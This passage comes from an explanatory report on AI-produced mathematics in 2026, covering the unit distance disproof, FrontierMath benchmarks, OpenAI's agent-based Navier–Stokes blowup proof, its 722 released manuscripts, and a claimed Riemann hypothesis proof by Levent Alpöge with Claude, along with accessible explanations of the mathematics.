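3. Collect all the points in a bounded region. For the points that are not too near the edge, each of these moves leads to another point in the collection.
4. Keep only one coordinate of each point. A complex number is a point on a plane, so this gives a flat arrangement in which all those pairs are 1 apart.

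As f increases, the number of points and the number of pairs both grow exponentially. If there were n = 100^f points and 110^f pairs, the number of pairs would be about n^1.02 for every f, because log 110 divided by log 100 is about 1.02. The difficulty is finding larger and larger number systems that have enough numbers of the kind in step 2 without spreading the points too thinly. The model used a theory that Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich developed in the 1960s, which provides an infinite series of suitable systems.

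### Who checked it, and why people had missed it

The model wrote the proof in one attempt, and people then used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to improve the presentation. OpenAI chose the first outside mathematicians who checked the proof. Nine mathematicians then published their own shorter proof in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom et al., 2026), with comments from each of them. The shorter proof takes a few pages, so readers with the right background can check the result without having to trust OpenAI.

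Noga Alon writes that probably every mathematician working in combinatorial geometry had thought about the problem. Erdős had offered $500 for a solution either way. Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading mathematics journal, without hesitation. By this report's definition, the solution was the first major open result that AI produced without human guidance.

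The disproof is a construction, like AlphaEvolve's results, but a search guided by scores would probably never have found it. By a rough calculation from the two formulas, Erdős's grid gives more pairs until the number of points has more than 10²⁰ digits, so a program that compared arrangements of a few thousand points would have scored the grid higher.

Mathematicians who considered larger number systems had a similar problem. Sawin explains that any fixed system of the right type gives the same bound as Erdős's grid, so nothing suggests that a series of ever larger systems would do better. Jacob Tsimerman had briefly looked for a counterexample in this area and had thought of letting the systems grow, but that approach was daunting and often fails. The tiling problem at the 2025 Olympiad was hard for the same reason.

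Bloom adds that few people had seriously tried to disprove the conjecture, because Erdős believed it, and that those who work on such problems rarely know the necessary number theory. Most of the model's written reasoning was an attempt to find a counterexample. The model could also draw on both fields and work for a long time on an approach that would probably fail.

### Why FrontierMath Tier 4 stopped being useful

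Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, a set of math problems whose answers a program can check. When Epoch AI launched Tier 4 in July 2025 with 50 problems, the best model solved about 5%. In June 2026 Epoch AI published a corrected version with 43 Tier 4 problems, after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on this version by September and then solved the last problem no AI had solved.

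The two scores are not exactly comparable, because a model could not get full marks while some answer keys were wrong. But correcting those errors cannot explain most of the rise from 5% to nearly 100%. Models had become far better at this kind of problem. Tier 4 cannot measure further progress, however, because a model much better than Astra would get almost the same score.

On 1 September 2026 Epoch AI introduced *FrontierMath Erdős*, a test with much more room for improvement. In it, Adamczewski and Bloom present 68 problems that Bloom chose from the 652 Erdős problems still open. He picked those that seemed hardest and most interesting, and included only problems whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person had found it. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, without help, on a budget of $300 per problem. Astra did best of the five systems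 tested, solving two problems (3%).

Nobody had published an answer to any of these problems when the test began, so a model cannot score well by remembering one. Guessing does not work either, because Lean rejects incomplete proofs. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) explains that Erdős problems were already an informal measure of progress, and that the test was meant to make that measure more rigorous. The problems and the budget stay the same, so later models' scores can be compared with Astra's.

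The measure is still imperfect. A model might find a proof but fail to write it in Lean within the budget. With only two successes so far, a score of three or four could be luck. People may also publish solutions to some of the problems, which developers could then train on.

### Was AI only solving easy problems?

In the first half of 2026, a common argument that AI's progress in mathematics would soon plateau was that it was solving only easy problems that nobody had seriously tried. Terence Tao of UCLA, another Fields Medal winner, keeps a public record of AI solutions to Erdős problems. He has pointed out that these problems vary enormously in difficulty, and that many are easy ones that few people have looked at.

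Early in the year, the evidence fitted this argument well. Google DeepMind's system had found new solutions to only 0.7% of the problems it tried, and its developers acknowledged that these had been obscure. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto observes in the *Remarks* that the best autonomous results had come from running AI on whole lists of problems and keeping the few it solved.

Some people went further and dismissed all Erdős problems as trivial. On 16 April Bloom responded with a list of ten that were important and hard, including the unit distance problem. He expected AI to make some progress on a couple of them eventually, but OpenAI announced its disproof of the unit distance conjecture only five weeks later. Because Bloom had already listed the problem, nobody could fairly say it had been neglected.

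But the unit distance problem may have been easier than its reputation. Gowers suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by the shortest set of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. Here the hints might be to look for a counterexample, to try other number systems, and to let those systems grow while keeping the primes small. He guesses that Guth and Nets Katz's proof about a closely related problem would need many more. He first thought OpenAI's result was a proof of the conjecture, and spent an evening wondering whether mathematicians would soon be obsolete. He was relieved to learn that it was a counterexample, which a program might find by trying many things and getting lucky.

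In the *Remarks*, Melanie Matchett Wood says she thinks a group of experts like the nine authors would have found the counterexample if they had spent a similar amount of time looking for one, but nobody had a reason to assemble such a group. She also warns that a published success does not show how often AI has claimed a proof and been wrong.

Gowers nevertheless bet in May that progress was not about to plateau, and that AI would soon solve many problems that people could not dismiss as easier than expected. At the start of August, OpenAI published ten more results, this time from Astra, including proofs as well as counterexamples. According to Noqta (2026), one was a proof of Ehrhart's volume conjecture, which gives the largest possible volume of a convex shape whose centre of mass is the only grid point inside it. Another was the first improvement since 1978 to the general upper limit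 on how densely spheres can fill high-dimensional space. SiliconANGLE reported that Bloom ranked the ten results above the unit distance disproof. None had been peer reviewed, though all came with Lean proofs.

The same model solved only two of Bloom's 68 problems, and selection probably explains much of the difference. OpenAI chose which results to announce, while Bloom fixed his problems before the test. Noqta puts the total cost of the ten results at about $2,000, which is less per problem than the $300 budget in Bloom's test, but this figure means little unless we know how many other problems Astra tried. To avoid such selection, *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) tests models on a random sample of mathematicians' published conjectures.

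The argument that AI solved only neglected problems was therefore right about most of the problems AI had solved by early 2026, but wrong as a prediction that AI would get no further. Bloom estimated in September that AI had previously solved only three to five Erdős problems as difficult as those in his test. That is a small number, but four months after the unit distance result, AI had solved some problems that people had not neglected.

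Another argument for a stall is that major open problems may need new mathematics. In March, Tao, quoted by Understanding AI, said that mathematicians prize problems like the Riemann hypothesis partly because they are "pretty sure a new type of mathematics has to be created", or a new connection found between distant areas. The unit distance disproof made such a connection, but it used number theory that people had already developed. Litt thinks a clever argument is rarely enough to solve a well-known problem in his own field, algebraic and arithmetic geometry, and that most of these problems need new theory.

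## September and October 2026: a Navier–Stokes solution and 722 manuscripts

On 8 September 2026, less than four months after the unit distance disproof, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the six remaining Millennium Prize Problems. The problem is to determine whether the standard equations for the flow of liquids and gases can break down. Specialists had worked on it for decades, so it was not an easy problem that people had ignored.

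### What the problem asks

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law, force equals mass times acceleration, to a fluid. They treat the fluid as continuous and ignore its molecules. For a fluid of constant density, the main equation is

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f

Here u is the velocity at each point and time, p is the pressure, ν is the viscosity (the fluid's internal friction), and f is any outside force, such as stirring. The left side is the acceleration of a small piece of fluid as it moves along. On the right, pressure differences push the fluid, and viscosity evens out differences in velocity.

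The question is whether a three-dimensional flow that starts out smooth stays smooth forever or can reach infinite speed within a finite time, which mathematicians call a blowup or singularity. Real water cannot move infinitely fast, so a blowup would mean the equations had stopped describing the fluid. In 1934 Jean Leray showed that a smooth flow stays smooth for at least a short time, and that solutions in a looser sense last forever, as Hindustan Times' *For 90 years, nobody could prove fluid equations always work* explains.

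In three dimensions, the main quantity that mathematicians can control is the fluid's total energy, and this is not enough to rule out a blowup. A whirl that turned into a copy of itself with half the width and twice the speed would have an eighth of the volume and four times the energy per unit of volume, so half the total energy. The equations allow this rescaling if the copy also evolves four times as fast. If the first whirl took one second to shrink, the next would take a quarter of a second, the one after that a sixteenth, and infinitely many steps would finish in 4/3 seconds. By then the speed would have grown without limit, even though the whirl's energy kept falling. The open question was whether a fluid could do anything like this.

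Charles Fefferman of Princeton wrote the Clay Institute's official description, which lists four statements. A proof of any one of them would solve the problem. Statement A is that smooth flows in infinite space stay smooth forever if no outside force acts on them. Statement B is the same claim for a box whose opposite sides are joined. Statements C and D are that a flow can break down in infinite space and in the box, respectively, and they allow a smooth outside force. A and C could both be true, because a fluid might break down only when an outside force acts on it.

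OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the company's system proved C and D. The fluid starts at rest, and a smooth force sets it moving. A vortex forms, spirals inwards and stretches into a thin thread, and its speed becomes infinite in a finite time while the fluid's energy stays finite. The smoothness matters because an infinite force could make a fluid infinitely fast without proving anything interesting. In OpenAI's construction, the other terms in the equation become enormous but almost cancel, so the force needed to balance them stays smooth.

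### How to build a blowup in layers

Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who work in Madrid, had developed this general approach over several years before OpenAI's agents used it. Most specialists were instead using computers to simulate a possible blowup and then bounding the errors, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*.

Tao (2026), in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium*, describes the approach in general terms:

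1. Start with a smooth flow that solves the equations under some smooth force.
2. Add a fine, fast ripple that appears shortly before the planned blowup. Choose it so that the old flow and the ripple together almost solve the equations under the old force.
3. Correct the force to make up the small difference. The ripple can be large even though the correction is tiny.
4. Repeat with ever finer ripples. In the limit the flow blows up, and the corrections add up to a finite force.

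It is hard to keep the total force smooth, meaning differentiable any number of times. Suppose the correction in round k is a wave with frequency 10^k, so each differentiation multiplies its size by 10^k. If the wave has height 10^(−3k), its third derivative has size 1 in every round, and the infinite sum of these derivatives does not converge. If the height is instead 10^(−k²), the derivatives of every order eventually shrink fast enough for their sum to converge.

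By 2023 Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had constructed a blowup for a version of the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, but the force they used was not smooth. On 7 September 2026 Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, announced blowups with smooth forces for three simpler sets of equations, including the Euler equations in three dimensions. They had used AI heavily. Tao wrote that their variant of the method would probably extend to Navier–Stokes, and that this looked feasible in the near future. OpenAI announced its proof hours later.

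An expert therefore already thought the problem was within reach. The result is less surprising than the problem's fame suggests, because people had found the approach and done much of the work. But nobody had published the last part, which was enough to settle a Millennium problem.

### Ten thousand agents for 88 hours

OpenAI had been training the new model since 28 August. On 1 September its staff heard rumours that somebody had solved two Millennium problems, and they decided to try the model on all the open ones. They ran many copies of the model as agents that could run code, search a stored copy of the internet and message each other. Some groups had to prove statement A or B, and others C or D.

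OpenAI also gave the agents easier problems, including whether solutions to the Euler equations can blow up without any outside force. Nearly 100 agents proved in about 50 hours that this can happen. OpenAI's staff then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler proof. The staff also used Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the other groups.

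The successful group had about 10,000 agents running at once. It finished on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours writing the proof in Lean and checking it.

By OpenAI's account, the agents came up with the mathematical ideas. But people chose the problem, decided when to abandon the other problems, and directed the sharing of ideas. The run also provides little evidence about the other Millennium problems, because OpenAI moved agents away from them after a few days.

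The reported costs differ because they measure different things. Sébastien Bubeck, who led the effort, estimated that the computing cost several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine. Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'* reports that OpenAI representatives gave a figure of $15 million at a press conference, but this is what a customer would have paid for a similar effort. The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens on Navier–Stokes and 300 billion on all the problems. The $15 million works out to about $115 per million tokens if it covers only Navier–Stokes, or $50 if it covers everything. Either way, OpenAI spent at least several thousand times the $300 per problem that Epoch AI allows in its test on open Erdős problems.

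### How far others have checked the proof

OpenAI published a written proof and the Lean files, so others can run the check themselves. They also have to confirm that the formal statement means the same as Fefferman's statement C, which Lean cannot check.

Fefferman told Quanta Magazine that he was thrilled the problem was solved. On 11 September the Clay Institute said the problem had "apparently been settled" and its review would be "deliberately unhurried", according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*. The institute considers a solution only after it has been in print for two years and mathematicians generally accept it, so a decision is unlikely before late 2028. OpenAI says it does not intend to claim the prize.

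These reactions are encouraging, but they are not referees' reports. Six weeks after the announcement, Quanta Magazine still distinguished a later AI proof, which experts had worked through, from other recent AI proofs.

Also on 11 September, 25 Fields medallists signed an open letter criticizing AI companies for putting speed ahead of verification, attribution and the sharing of understanding (Voss, 2026, *AI Ethics Row Over OpenAI's Navier-Stokes Proof*). Speed is no reason to distrust a proof that has passed a Lean check. But attribution matters, because a correct proof is weak evidence of a model's ability if the main ideas came from someone else's unpublished work.

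### The dispute with Buckmaster and Alpöge

Buckmaster raised this possibility in a public statement on 7 September. He and Alpöge had worked together for about a year. Alpöge works at Anthropic, but Buckmaster says that the project was personal and that neither employer was involved. They used several companies' models and kept their drafts in OpenAI's Codex.

Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's breakthrough solution for the elusive Navier-Stokes problem overshadowed by plagiarism controversy* gives the dates from Buckmaster's statement. The pair had their Euler result on 15 August and a Lean proof of it by 22 August. On 3 September Alpöge told Buckmaster of rumours that Anthropic had solved a major problem. Buckmaster emailed a mathematician at OpenAI to explain that the work was not Anthropic's. The mathematician asked for details, wrote that it would be useful to avoid competing, and offered computing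 time. Buckmaster learned in two calls with the mathematician and Bubeck on 6 September that OpenAI had a Navier–Stokes proof.

Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI turned to the problem after hearing about his work, and that it used an approach almost nobody else was pursuing. He says he got no answer when he asked whether OpenAI had trained the model on the pair's Codex sessions, and that somebody at OpenAI asked him why he would ruin his career.

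According to Engadget's *What's going on with OpenAI and the Navier-Stokes controversy?*, Buckmaster says he turned down two offers. One was to publish the pair's partial result a day before OpenAI published its full solution. The other was to write up the Navier–Stokes result himself, crediting OpenAI's model but leaving out Alpöge.

Bubeck called the allegations "false and inflammatory" and denied asking Buckmaster to remove Alpöge's name. OpenAI says it contacted the pair because it believed they had also solved Navier–Stokes, and that it offered a joint announcement recognizing their priority. It accepts that they were first to prove the Euler result with a smooth force. It says neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of the pair's work before the pair released it.

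On 8 September OpenAI said it could not rule out that anonymized data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models, though it thought this unlikely. It later said an internal investigation had shown that Buckmaster's Codex prompts could not have influenced the system. Outsiders have to rely on OpenAI's account of that investigation.

The similarity between the proofs is weak evidence of copying. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof used a method similar to the pair's. But both proofs built on Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's work, which the agents could have read online. Bubeck also says that OpenAI's proof for the Euler equations, which uses no outside force, uses a completely different method from the pair's.

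The dates are also inconclusive. OpenAI says it concentrated on Navier–Stokes because the Euler agents had succeeded. If those agents started at the same time as the other agents, they finished on about 3 or 4 September. But Buckmaster's email arrived on 3 September, and an email from a specialist in fluid equations could have suggested which problem the rumours were about.

Both sides agree that rumours prompted OpenAI's effort. Even a vague rumour helps, because it suggests that current methods can solve a famous problem and that it may be worth spending millions of dollars to try. There was no such hint for the unit distance problem. The Navier–Stokes run is therefore good evidence that a large group of agents can finish a very difficult proof, but weaker evidence that they would have chosen the right problem and approach without the rumours.

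### A stronger result in November

OpenAI's blowup starts with a fluid at rest, so it needs an outside force. On 20 November Alpöge and Buckmaster posted a 79-page paper claiming that a fluid already moving smoothly can blow up without any force. This claim is stronger than OpenAI's result. It would refute statement A and also prove C, because a force of zero is smooth.

Tao (2026) writes in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof follows one of the routes that specialists had expected to work. It does not use layers. A computer first finds an approximate flow that keeps turning into a smaller, faster copy of itself, much like the shrinking whirl described earlier. The proof then shows that an exact solution must exist close to the approximate one. In a simpler argument of this kind, 1.414² is slightly less than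 2 and 1.415² is slightly more, so the square root of 2 must lie between 1.414 and 1.415.

The approximate flow is a large set of numbers that anyone checking the proof needs. Alpöge and Buckmaster released a Lean formalization, but not the file of numerical data that a key step depends on. The file was still missing on 25 November, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, so outsiders could not yet check the whole proof. Tao thinks the general strategy is clear but the paper needs more work to be a proper, professionally written proof.

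A companion paper with Matei Coiculescu proves that solutions to the Euler equations can also blow up without a force, the result OpenAI's agents had reported in September. Tao describes this paper as human-readable, and it too has a Lean proof.

### 722 manuscripts from about 4,000 problems

A single success on a famous problem does not show how often a model succeeds. In September OpenAI also said that its internal model had solved more than 100 long-standing open problems, but did not say which ones. Mathematicians complained that they could not check the claim.

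On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* explains that a family can contain a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. The average result took as much computing as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Nearly all the results came from one agent answering one prompt, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*, which cites Scientific American. By contrast, 10,000 agents worked on Navier–Stokes.

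Some of the claims concern well-known problems. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which is about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain puzzles. It also lists a claimed solution to the free group factor problem, a question about infinite-dimensional algebra from the 1940s. Mathematicians had not confirmed either result when the manuscripts came out.

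Dividing 372 families by 4,000 problems gives a solve rate of about 9%. Using the 722 manuscripts would give 18%, but that would count many results more than once. Even 9% is only a rough estimate, for several reasons:

- OpenAI chose the 4,000 problems. If many were obscure questions that a specialist could answer in a week, 9% is much less impressive than if most were famous.
- The company describes the results as solutions to open problems or significant progress on them. If a third of the families contained only partial progress, the rate for full solutions would be about 6%.
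- OpenAI published only results that it judged significant enough. The model may have solved other problems that the company left out, which would make the true rate higher.
- A few results, including one about the zeta function, did not come from the standard procedure, so they do not belong in a solve rate for that procedure.
- Some of the proofs may be wrong, and some of the results may already have been in the literature.

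Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that about 42% of the main results had a formal proof in Lean. If each family has one main result, that is about 156 results, or 4% of the problems tried. Their logic is the least in doubt, but Lean cannot show that they are new or important. Some of the other results may well be correct too, since OpenAI was still adding formal proofs.

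Both 4% and 9% are far above the 0.7% of Erdős problems for which Google DeepMind's system found new solutions in January. But the problems were different, so the comparison cannot show how much models improved in those nine months. Running the new model on Epoch AI's fixed list of Erdős problems with the same budget could show this better.

### Corrections and conflicting counts

Errors turned up almost immediately. On 7 October OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts after somebody found a sign error in a proof. It also revised 14 others, some to repair a proof and others to clarify the conditions under which a result holds. Those 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the 722, but this is not an error rate. Few people could have read even one long proof carefully by then, so later checks will probably find more mistakes.

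The withdrawal explains why some articles count 722 manuscripts and others 719. Articles that give 372 are counting families. Quanta Magazine counts 377 results and Understanding AI counts 706, probably because each counted on a different date or used a different rule for what a separate result is. None of these totals is the number of problems solved.

Before the release, OpenAI consulted the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, a panel of mathematicians at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. The group had urged AI companies to publish results promptly and to disclose the model, prompts and computing power used, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. OpenAI published estimates of the computing power and the number of problems it had tried, which readers need to calculate a rough solve rate.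 Most earlier announcements had lacked these figures.

International Business Times reports that OpenAI did not name the model or publish the prompts. A prompt can contain anything from the bare problem to a detailed plan for the proof, so outsiders cannot tell how much help the model had until they can read the prompts. The advisory group has not endorsed the results.

### The quasi-Riemann hypothesis

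One result from the October release got far more attention than the others. It states that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. This proves the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, because the zero-free region has the same width at every height. By symmetry, all non-trivial zeros have real part between 1/8 and 7/8, the middle three quarters of the critical strip.

All the earlier zero-free regions became narrower with height, and the classical argument shows why. Suppose there were a zero at 1 + it, on the edge of the strip. For Euler's product over the primes to be zero, most of its factors must make it smaller, which requires p^(it) to be close to −1 for most primes p. Its square, p^(2it), would then be close to 1, so at twice the height the factors would make the product larger, and the zeta function would be infinite at 1 + 2it. But it is infinite only at s = 1, so there is no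 zero at 1 + it.

If the supposed zero is slightly to the left of the edge, the function has to be very large at twice the height, but not infinite. To get a contradiction, mathematicians need a limit on how large it can be there, and the limit they can prove grows with the logarithm of the height. The argument therefore excludes higher zeros only if they are closer to the edge.

*The integrated explicit analytic number theory network* (Tao, 2026) cites a precise version that Michael Mossinghoff and Tim Trudgian published in 2015. Their region is 1/(R log t) wide at height t, where R is about 5.567. The table compares it with the new result.

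| Height | Width of the 2015 region | Width of the new region |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹² | 0.0065 | 0.125 |
| 10¹⁰⁰ | 0.00078 | 0.125 |
| 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | 0.000078 | 0.125 |

The new result adds nothing useful at the lowest of these heights, because computers had already checked that all the zeros there are on the critical line, but no computer will ever check the zeros near height 10¹⁰⁰.

The result limits the error in the estimated number of primes up to x to about x^(7/8). When x is one trillion, that limit is about 32 billion, too large to be useful when there are only 37.6 billion primes to count. But when x is 10¹⁰⁰, it guarantees roughly the first ten digits of the estimate, compared with about 46 from the full Riemann hypothesis. No earlier bound had reduced the error by any fixed power of x.

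Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University calls the implications "staggering" in Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). He says that, in a sense, most consequences of the Riemann hypothesis already follow from the weaker version. Many arguments work as long as the error is smaller than x by some fixed power, but others depend on which power it is. For example, an error of x^(7/8) guarantees a prime within about that distance of any large number x, but Roger Baker, Glyn Harman and János Pintz proved a stronger result in 2001, that there is a prime within x^0.525.

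The proof uses hidden connections between existing concepts, according to Quanta Magazine, although mathematicians had long expected that a proof would need new ones. Alexander Dunn of the Georgia Institute of Technology calls it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". It relies partly on techniques that he and Radziwiłł pioneered, and they were among the number theorists who then worked through it. Their familiarity with the methods probably helped them understand the proof within two weeks. Their assessment is better evidence than OpenAI's announcement, because they know the field well enough to tell which parts of the argument are new.

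Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford University called the proof the most significant achievement of AI in mathematics so far, "by quite a margin". Roberts's *'Breathtaking', 'devastating'* reports that Alex Kontorovich, chair of mathematics at Rutgers University, said a person who had produced it would immediately win a Fields Medal. Both spoke before Alpöge released his proof of the full hypothesis in November.

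It is less clear how much help the model had. The zeta result is one of the exceptions to OpenAI's standard procedure, so the average of three hours of computing may not apply to it. People also edited the write-up to make it easier to read. But the proof weakens the argument that AI will stall at problems that need new mathematics, because number theorists turned out to have the necessary ideas already. Nobody can be sure in advance which other famous problems can be solved with existing ideas.

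## November 2026: the proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, just over six weeks after OpenAI published the quasi-Riemann result, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic posted a four-page note on his website saying he believed he had found a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis with Claude. He released no paper, but he did release 14 archives of Lean code. According to Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026), they contain 175,187 files and 17,374,215 lines. Volunteers counted about 819,000 theorems and lemmas in them, according to Maier's *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (2026). That is nearly four times as many as the Mathlib library held in May 2025.

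All this code leads to five theorems. One is the Riemann hypothesis, and the other four extend it to Dirichlet L-functions, which are relatives of the zeta function. One of the simplest is

L(s) = 1 − 1/3^s + 1/5^s − 1/7^s + …

The sum runs over the odd numbers, with a plus sign for those that leave remainder 1 when divided by 4 and a minus sign for those that leave remainder 3. The zeros of this function control how evenly the primes are split between the two groups. Up to 100, 11 primes leave remainder 1 and 13 leave remainder 3. If all the non-trivial zeros have real part 1/2, the difference between the two counts up to x can grow at most slightly faster than √x.

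Mathematicians call this extension the generalized Riemann hypothesis, although some use that name for much broader families of functions, which Alpöge's theorems do not cover. Jonathan Keating of Oxford told Hindustan Times that the generalization is "vastly more important" than the original. Number theorists had assumed it in large parts of their field. Before the end of the month, *Sharp tails for arguments of Dirichlet $L$-functions* (2026) cited the new Lean theorems by name.

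The choice of problem also removes the doubt that AI was solving only famous problems that happened to be easy. The blogger thezvi points out in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as a test of AI more often than any other problem.

### Who did what, by Alpöge's account

Alpöge's note includes a timeline that he says Claude compiled. It covers 41 days of work, starting with the entry "Stepanov determinant" on 6 October, the day OpenAI published the quasi-Riemann proof. Around 20 October Alpöge and Claude were trying several approaches, including one through the distribution of primes. On 15 November they found a combination of methods that worked, and the last entry, for 16 November, is "GRH" (generalized Riemann hypothesis).

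Alpöge credits himself with the direction. He had been preparing for the problem since he was a student, and he had the idea of combining two techniques that worked in a simplified version of the problem. He then guided Claude to a fuller setting that resembled the simplified one. After that, he writes, Claude amazed him dozens of times and "far outpaced" him near the end. His one specific example is Claude's suggestion of how long to make a chain of operations called theta lifts.

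Reports disagree about who thought of the chain. Maier attributes it to Claude, while Hindustan Times credits Alpöge with the chain and Claude only with its length. In the passage thezvi quotes, Alpöge writes that ideas from the toy setting "led us to examine chaining theta lifts", so he seems to regard the chain as joint work and its length as Claude's.

This account warrants caution because Alpöge works for the company that sells Claude and published the note the day after the company's shares began trading. He also drew his description of Claude's part from a machine-written summary, and warned in a footnote that it "might make zero sense". According to International Business Times' *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026), he admits to limited mastery of some of the mathematics, particularly higher-rank automorphic forms.

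Outsiders cannot check the division of work. Alpöge has not released his prompts or said how much computing power he used, and Anthropic declined to comment, according to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*. The model was an unreleased version of Claude. In August, Anthropic reported that Claude had tried the problem and failed. Either a better model or Alpöge's guidance could explain the later success.

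Steven Strogatz, a mathematician at Cornell, compared the pair to "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse" (New York Times, reproduced in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*). The comparison seems fair on the evidence so far. The proof shows that a model working with an expert number theorist can settle one of the most famous conjectures in mathematics, but not that the model could have done so alone, the way OpenAI's model solved the unit distance problem.

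### Stepanov's method

The timeline's first entry refers to Sergei Stepanov, who in 1969 found a new proof of an analogue of the Riemann hypothesis for finite number systems. (André Weil had proved a more general version in the 1940s.) For a small example, use only the numbers 0 to 4, and replace every result by its remainder after division by 5. The equation

y² = x³ + x + 1

then has eight solutions. When x is 2, for instance, the right side is 11, which leaves remainder 1. Both y = 1 and y = 4 work, because 1 and 16 also leave remainder 1.

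With a prime p in place of 5, there are p² pairs of x and y, and the two sides should agree for about one pair in p, so there should be about p solutions. The analogue of the Riemann hypothesis for equations like this one is that the actual number of solutions differs from p by at most 2√p. In the example it differs by 3, and 2√5 is about 4.5. As with the primes, the error is at most roughly a square root.

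Stepanov's argument uses the fact that a polynomial of degree D, unless it is zero everywhere, has at most D zeros. This remains true if one counts repeated zeros repeatedly. For example, (x − 3)²(x − 1) has degree 3, and its zero at 3 counts twice, so mathematicians say that zero has multiplicity 2. The proof works roughly like this, ignoring constant factors in the error terms:

1. Let N be the number of values of x that make the right side of the equation a non-zero square. Each of them gives two solutions, so N should be about p/2.
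2. Construct a polynomial that has a zero of multiplicity m at every one of these N values. Its degree must be at least N × m.
3. Keep the degree low. Stepanov's construction needs a degree of about mp/2, plus extra terms of about p and m².
4. Divide by m. N is then at most p/2, plus errors of about p/m and m.

A larger m reduces the first error and increases the second. When m is about √p, both errors are about √p. If p is close to a million, a multiplicity of 1,000 gives errors of around 1,000 in a count of 500,000. With a multiplicity of 1, the possible error would be larger than the count itself. The same argument for non-squares gives a matching lower limit.

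Stepanov used derivatives to construct such a polynomial. A polynomial has a zero of multiplicity at least 2 at a point if both it and its derivative are zero there, and higher multiplicities require more derivatives to be zero. Each requirement gives an equation for the polynomial's coefficients. If there are more coefficients than equations, a suitable polynomial exists.

### What replaces multiplicity

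Whole numbers behave like polynomials in many ways. Being divisible by a prime is like having a zero at a point, so 45, which is 3² × 5, has something like a double zero at 3. But a whole number does not vary, so it has no useful derivative, and multiplicity defined through derivatives has no obvious meaning for it. Mathematicians therefore can't use equations in derivatives to force a number to have repeated factors, as they can to force a polynomial to have repeated zeros.

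A number with many factors would be useful, because a nonzero whole number is at least as large as each of its divisors. A classical argument about primes uses 184,756, the number of ways to choose 10 things from 20. Every prime between 10 and 20 divides it, so their product is at most 184,756. In general, the number of ways to choose n things from 2n is less than 4^n, so the logarithms of the primes between n and 2n add up to less than 1.39n.

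The true total is close to n, so this limit is about 39% too high. If a number were divisible by the mth power of each prime, and not much larger than that requires, dividing its logarithm by m would give a far more accurate limit. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* describes a similar conflict at the centre of the new proof, between highly divisible objects and a limit on their size.

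Proving the hypothesis requires only an upper limit on the primes, not a lower one as well. Each zero of the zeta function adds a wave to the prime count, and a wave that goes too low at some points goes too high at others. A zero to the right of the critical line would therefore repeatedly push the count above a limit of roughly square-root size.

According to Alpöge, theta lifts supply the missing multiplicity. A theta function is a sum over square numbers, such as

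θ(t) = 1 + 2e^(−πt) + 2e^(−4πt) + 2e^(−9πt) + …

For every positive t, θ(1/t) equals √t · θ(t), a symmetry that is not obvious from the formula for θ. For example, θ(1/4) is twice θ(4). Riemann used this identity to prove the symmetry between the zeta function's values at s and 1 − s.

Automorphic forms are functions with many symmetries of this kind, one for each member of a group of transformations. A theta lift turns an automorphic form for one group into an automorphic form for another. It multiplies the original form by a theta function that has the symmetries of both groups, then averages over the first group, which leaves a function with the symmetries of the second. In a chain, each lift starts from the result of the previous one. The groups in Alpöge and Claude's chain are unitary groups, whose members move points in a complex space without changing their distance from the origin.

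Each lift in the chain imitates multiplicity. For a sum over the primes up to X, Claude suggested a chain of about √X lifts, or about a million when X is a trillion. This matches Stepanov's method, in which the best multiplicity is about √p. Alpöge asks what else the length could have been, but he expects it to make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs", presumably because they normally use a few theta lifts at a time, not a number that grows with the size of the problem.

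This explains the strategy, but a proof also has to show that the lifts produce enough divisibility and that the results stay small enough, which takes much more mathematics. Maier's long list of ingredients includes Iwasawa theory and relative trace formulas, two advanced areas of number theory.

### What each check rules out

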